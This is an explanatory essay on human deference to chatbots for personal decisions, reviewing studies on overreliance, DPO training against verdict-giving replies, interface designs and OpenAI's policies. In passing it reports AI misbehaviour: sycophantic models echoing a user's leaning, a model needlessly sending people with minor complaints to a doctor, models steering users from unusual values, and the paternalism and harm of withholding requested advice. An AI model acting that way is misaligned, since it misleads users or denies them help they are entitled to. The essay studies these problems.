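Deference is often sensible. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who says that matter has more than four phases. Most listeners can't check this, but they are right to believe it because physicists know about such things. Landes and colleagues contrast this with a friend who says that buying a certain mountain bike is a bad idea. The friend may know nothing about bikes, but can point out that the buyer only needs to ride five flat miles to work. The buyer can see that the friend is right without trusting them.

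Deferring to a chatbot is reasonable on the same terms as deferring to the physicist. The user needs good reason to think that the chatbot is more reliable than they are on that kind of question, has the relevant facts and isn't just repeating what they hope to hear. A record of correct answers can give them reason to think it is more reliable. The oracles at Delphi and elsewhere had no such record that outsiders could check, apart from stories like the one about Croesus's tortoise.

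In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. Forecasting is a good test because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One forecast is little evidence of skill, but the better forecaster will usually have the lower average over hundreds of questions.

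This is a good reason to take a strong AI forecaster seriously when it predicts whether an employer will cut jobs next year. But one reply in a chat window may be less accurate than a contest entry, and the contest had no questions about the user's own manager or marriage. The user would also have to supply facts that a forecaster can't look up.

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether to take a new job. Suppose that someone cares about money and time with family, and that everyone agrees on what each choice would bring. On a scale from 0 to 10, the new job scores 8 for money and 4 for family time, and the present job scores 5 and 7. If *w* is the weight the person gives to money, and 1 − *w* the weight they give to family time, the totals are

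$$\text{new job: } 8w+4(1-w)=4+4w \qquad \text{present job: } 5w+7(1-w)=7-2w$$

The new job is better if *w* is above 0.5, and the present job is better if *w* is below 0.5. Two people can therefore accept the same forecasts and rightly choose differently. A contest can show which forecaster gets the 8 and the 4 right, but it can't score *w* because there is no outcome to compare it with.

A chatbot might still help a person decide how much each consideration matters. It could predict which choice the person is likely to regret, and researchers could check such predictions by asking people later. But a prediction of regret would settle the decision only for someone who wants above all to avoid regret. A man who moves home to care for his father may expect to be less happy and think it right anyway. If he tells the chatbot this, he can defer to it about which jobs near his father's house would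 pay enough, while still deciding for himself what matters.

Some philosophers defend more deference than this because they think an artificial adviser could correct people's biases. A few would let a machine make moral decisions if it made them better than people do. Others reply that somebody who believes eating meat is wrong only because an adviser said so doesn't understand why it is wrong, and may handle the next question no better. The two sides disagree about whether making a good decision is enough or whether people should also understand the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues think people should understand the reasons, and they object to moral deference even when the advice is good. Their experiments measured how people respond to advice, not how they should respond, so the results aren't evidence for or against that objection.

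Much less is at stake when a person chooses between two restaurants they like equally. The chatbot may have no useful information about the evening ahead, and a second reply might name the other restaurant. Following the first reply is still reasonable, as flipping a coin would be, because either restaurant would do and more thought would take time.

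## Which design changes reduce deference?

A change that makes people follow a chatbot less often helps them only if most of the advice they stop following is bad. Researchers who test such changes need to measure both how often people accept bad advice (overreliance) and how often they reject good advice (underreliance). A warning that stopped everyone from using a chatbot would end overreliance, but people would also lose the chatbot's good advice.

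*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests judging both mistakes by their results, so that overreliance means relying on a model and not getting the desired outcome. By that standard, a person who follows sound advice and has bad luck has relied too much. Someone who changes jobs may also have to wait years to learn the outcome. Most experiments avoid these problems by using questions with known answers. The research closest to personal decisions has measured chatbots' replies, not what people did after reading them.

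### Training a chatbot to leave the verdict to the user

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of making chatbots behave less like oracles. They call a reply oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or wording itself. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", a reply that recommends doing one is oracular, even if it gives evidence. Replies that give facts about PhD programmes or encourage the person to reflect are not oracular. A language model sorted the replies, and it agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other.

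The first method adds a description of the user's goal to the question. All seven models tested gave fewer oracular replies when the user was described as wanting to figure the matter out themselves, and more when the user was described as wanting a fast answer. In another version, each model first guessed the user's goal. The three commercial models guessed "fast answer" for 47% to 58% of the questions, while four small open models did so for at most 8%. A chatbot could ask the user instead of guessing. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals made no significant difference.

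The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes the model itself. The team collected personal questions that had received oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each. They then trained the four open models on 6,821 pairs, with the new reply marked as preferred and the original as rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

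Here *x* is the question, *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. The model gives a reply probability π₀ before training and π during training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model must move from its starting point to reduce the quantity.

Before training, the bracket is zero and the quantity is about 0.69. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token preferred reply 5% more probable and leaves the rejected reply's probability unchanged. The bracket then rises to about 9.8 and the quantity falls to about 0.32. The model learns to favour less oracular replies because the researchers marked them as preferred, and the formula doesn't measure whether those replies are more useful.

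Both methods reduced oracular replies by similar amounts. The main test used only questions whose original reply had been oracular, so a second random reply might have been less oracular even without any change to the model. But the same pattern appeared in a sample of 600 questions that were not selected this way. Gemini also did most of the judging, which could have favoured models trained on Gemini's writing.

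The less oracular models scored lower for quality, and those that had changed most scored lowest. The scores came from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which the reward model scored as less immediately helpful. Companies often train chatbots on similar scores, so the usual training may push models towards giving verdicts. But a low score could also reflect a real fault, such as asking a question that the user had already answered.

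Each of 198 participants saw ten pairs of replies, with an oracular reply from an original model and a non-oracular one from its retrained version in each pair. One group picked the reply they preferred, and they chose the retrained model's about 46% of the time. The other group picked the reply they would want if they were trying to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and they chose the retrained model's 53% of the time. The difference between the groups was significant, but the 53% was not significantly different from an even split.

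People slightly preferred the oracular replies in the moment. But they were judging answers to other people's questions, and may want something different when the decision is about their own job or relationship.

Cheng and colleagues did not have anyone make a decision with the altered chatbots, so it isn't known whether people would defer less, decide better or just go to another chatbot. A reply without a verdict can still steer someone. If four of the five considerations it lists are reasons to leave a job, most readers will see that it favours leaving.

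### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, measured how people used good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and chose between them at random.

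One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with the uncertain words highlighted. The fourth saw an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

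| Form of advice | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting the uncertain words helped people reject bad advice, and so did leaving out the answer. People given these versions also accepted less of the good advice, although those decreases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the rate at which people accepted good advice relative to bad. With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to accept good advice as bad, and with the disclaimer they were 1.62 times as likely.

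The value of highlighting depends on how good the advice is. If 90% of the advice that contradicts people were good, the table implies that they would respond correctly 64% of the time to plain advice (0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 44%) but only 53% of the time to highlighted advice. Highlighting would do better only if less than about 56% of such advice were good. Changes that make people more suspicious of all advice therefore become harder to justify as models improve.

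In the jar task, no version significantly improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so the evidence for the disclaimer comes from two logic questions. When the advice for the jars left out the final step of the calculation, people rejected 43% of bad advice instead of 15%, but accepted 67% of good advice instead of 91%. Any movement towards the advice counted as accepting it. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

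Highlighting may have worked poorly because it marked uncertainty about individual words rather than about the conclusion. The researchers coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A model can split its probability between "perhaps" and "maybe" while strongly favouring one conclusion. It can also give a high probability to every word after an early choice that could easily have gone the other way.

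People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had judged the advice correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they responded correctly. The disclaimer helped with this too, as people who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

### Explanations and sources

A chatbot can also give people something to check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with an imaginary model, half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

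| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people more likely to agree with the model when it was right and less likely to agree when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree in both cases. People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do).

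Even so, adding an explanation to the sources would help when the model is usually right, because people would trust it more. If a model is right 90% of the time, the table implies that people would answer correctly about 74% of the time with both an explanation and sources, and about 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues point out that fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer more convincing.

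Visible contradictions reduced agreement with wrong answers more, from 83.3% to 69.7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. In a reply about quitting a job, it might highlight advice to resign this week in one paragraph and advice to save six months' pay first in another.

Sources can answer only part of a personal question. An employee deciding whether to quit can follow a link to check how much notice they have to give, but not to find out whether they would regret leaving.

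### Deciding before the answer appears

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of getting people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The study predates ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

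Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three designs with two that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of those two also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low, but this made no significant difference.

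When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people who had to decide for themselves, wait or click before seeing its suggestion followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. They also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm.

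Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about as often with the designs (57%) as without them (56%). If the designs helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, they probably hurt a little when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages gives a success rate on those questions of about 67% with the designs, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once.

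When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst if they trusted the system most and most wanted to use it again. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore pick one that encourages overreliance. The designs also helped some people more than others. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

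More recently, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers tended to read the task carefully before they started and to work more independently after checking the reply. Those who relied more kept going back to the chatbot's text. This fits the idea that thinking first reduces deference but doesn't test it, because careful people may both read the task closely and rely less on the chatbot. A pop-up telling everyone to read the task first might not make careless users careful. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone decided before seeing any advice, and those shown plain advice still accepted more than half of the bad advice on the logic questions.

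Deciding first can also bias the advice if the user tells the chatbot their choice. A sycophantic model may recommend leaving to someone who types "I'm leaning towards leaving" before asking for advice. An interface could avoid this by storing the user's first choice and reasons without passing them to the model, then showing them next to the reply. The user could then check whether the reply had given them a new reason or only made them more confident.

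### Showing how often the answers agree

None of these designs shows users that the chatbot could have given a different answer. A design could do this by sampling several replies to the same question, grouping them by recommendation and showing the count, for example "8 of 10 answers recommended staying". It would also need a category for replies that recommend neither option.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate. If eight recommend staying, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%, but drawing 100 replies costs about ten times as much. Repeating one wording also misses the variation between wordings, which can be larger than the variation between replies to the same wording. A better test would include neutral rewordings and versions written from the other person's point of view.

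The share of answers that agree also depends on the temperature, which has nothing to do with the job. A company could bring agreement close to 100% by setting the temperature to zero, but this would add no information to the model.

Most replies can therefore agree and still be wrong, as when GPT-5.2 repeatedly told people with minor complaints to see a doctor. For questions with known answers, a company can measure how often the majority is right. If the majority was right on 70% of the medical questions where nine out of ten replies agreed, the display could show 70% instead of 90%. There is no record of right answers for questions like whether to leave a partner, so "9 of 10" shows only how often the model gave that answer.

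It isn't clear how users would interpret an agreement rate, the share of sampled answers that agree. In the experiment about Nobel laureates, most people who started with the right answer gave it up when two of three passages contradicted it. Seeing near-unanimity could increase deference, and people could take an even split as permission to do what they already wanted. Nobody seems to have tested showing an agreement rate to people making personal decisions.

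Users who see ten full answers first may pick a favourite before they notice how many of the others differ from it. Showing first how many answers support each option, and then the best case for each, would make that less likely. The display should also fix the number of answers in advance, or users could keep adding more until they got the count they wanted.

### Keeping discarded answers in view

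A simpler change to help people who press the regenerate button would be to keep every earlier answer on the screen and label the newest one, for example "Third answer. The first two recommended staying." No trial of this proposal seems to exist.

A "yes" on the third try is much weaker evidence than a "yes" on the first, but a user who has forgotten the earlier answers may not allow for that. A label showing those answers would remind the user of them, and it would take almost no extra computation because the chatbot has already written them.

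A label showing how many times someone has asked the same question would not stop them from choosing the answer they like. Some people might even feel more comfortable with a favourable third answer after seeing that they had considered two others. The label would also miss people who reword their question or start a new conversation, unless the chatbot could recognise the repeated question. To do that, it would have to store and compare personal questions, which some users would dislike.

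A trial could randomly assign people to see or not see the answers they discarded. It would use questions that have a correct answer but where people hope for a particular one, such as how well they did on a test they just took. The researchers could then check whether seeing the discarded answers made people's final estimates more accurate or only made them regenerate less often.

### What OpenAI promises, and what tests have found

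Companies can also design chatbots not to give a verdict on some questions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons. The company described its aim for personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding" and promised that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would come soon.

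OpenAI's general rules, published in its Model Spec, are less specific. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. When it announced an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the user's autonomy among its aims. It also ranks instructions by authority and puts as many as possible at the lowest level, where a user can override them just by implying a different wish. OpenAI says it does this to avoid being paternalistic. So if a rule against giving verdicts were at that level, a user could probably set it aside by writing "just tell me what to do".

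According to the same document, OpenAI's models in public use do not yet fully follow it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI has released the questions it used to test an earlier version, so outsiders can run them too. But there seems to be no published test of the promise about break-ups and similar decisions.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025), the nearest independent test, evaluated 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that could help people stay in control of their lives. One is "Defer Important Decisions", which here means that the model leaves the decision to the user. In each test, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on its answer. Another language model scores the reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

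In early trials the models consistently left such decisions to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by having the user argue that the model should decide, for example because of stress. Across all six behaviours, the models gave low to moderate support for users' control, with large differences between companies. A model can leave a decision to the user and still influence it. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at accepting a user's unusual values without steering them towards something more conventional.

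The results for everyday questions are less reassuring. When Cheng and colleagues gave several models the same personal questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave oracular replies most often. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the researchers used the model's programming interface, where ChatGPT's own instructions may have been missing, and also counted replies that interpreted or wrote a text message. The two sets of results can both be right if models leave the decision to end a marriage to the user but readily explain what a husband meant by "fine". That explanation could still influence what his wife does about the marriage.

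### Is it paternalistic to withhold a recommendation?

If a person asks for a recommendation and the chatbot has a useful opinion but replies with a list of questions, it overrides the person's decision to ask, for their own good. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem, which is that experienced users may know their question is vague and still want the best available answer rather than a request for more details.

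Withholding advice can also do harm. Someone who describes a sudden, terrible headache needs to be told to go to hospital, and could die if they get a balanced list of considerations instead. Someone who asks whether to go back to a partner who has threatened to kill them also needs direct advice. Both decisions are personal and high-stakes, so a rule based only on the stakes would withhold advice from the people who most need it. A better rule would also take into account whether the right answer depends on the person's own values. People want different things from a career or a marriage, but almost everyone wants to survive a brain haemorrhage.

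When a decision depends on the user's values, a chatbot can still give a definite answer for each set of priorities without choosing the priorities. It could recommend a new job if the user cares more about money and the present one if they care more about time with their family, and explain which facts would change that. A chatbot with a clear leaning might also do better to admit it, because a list of pros and cons that looks neutral can carry the same leaning without giving the user a chance to argue with it.

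Users disagree about how much direction they want. More than half of the people who donated their chat histories wanted at least as much direction as help with their own thinking. A chatbot that never gave verdicts would frustrate many of them, and some might switch to one that gives verdicts freely.

Letting each user choose whether to get recommendations would answer much of the objection, but when they choose matters. The donor who turned to AI for decisions when stressed would probably say yes if a chatbot offered a recommendation in the middle of a crisis. The same person might ask it to hold back if it asked in a quiet week how to handle such questions in future. A chatbot that later followed the second answer would be following the user's own rule, though it would still need to let them change their mind.
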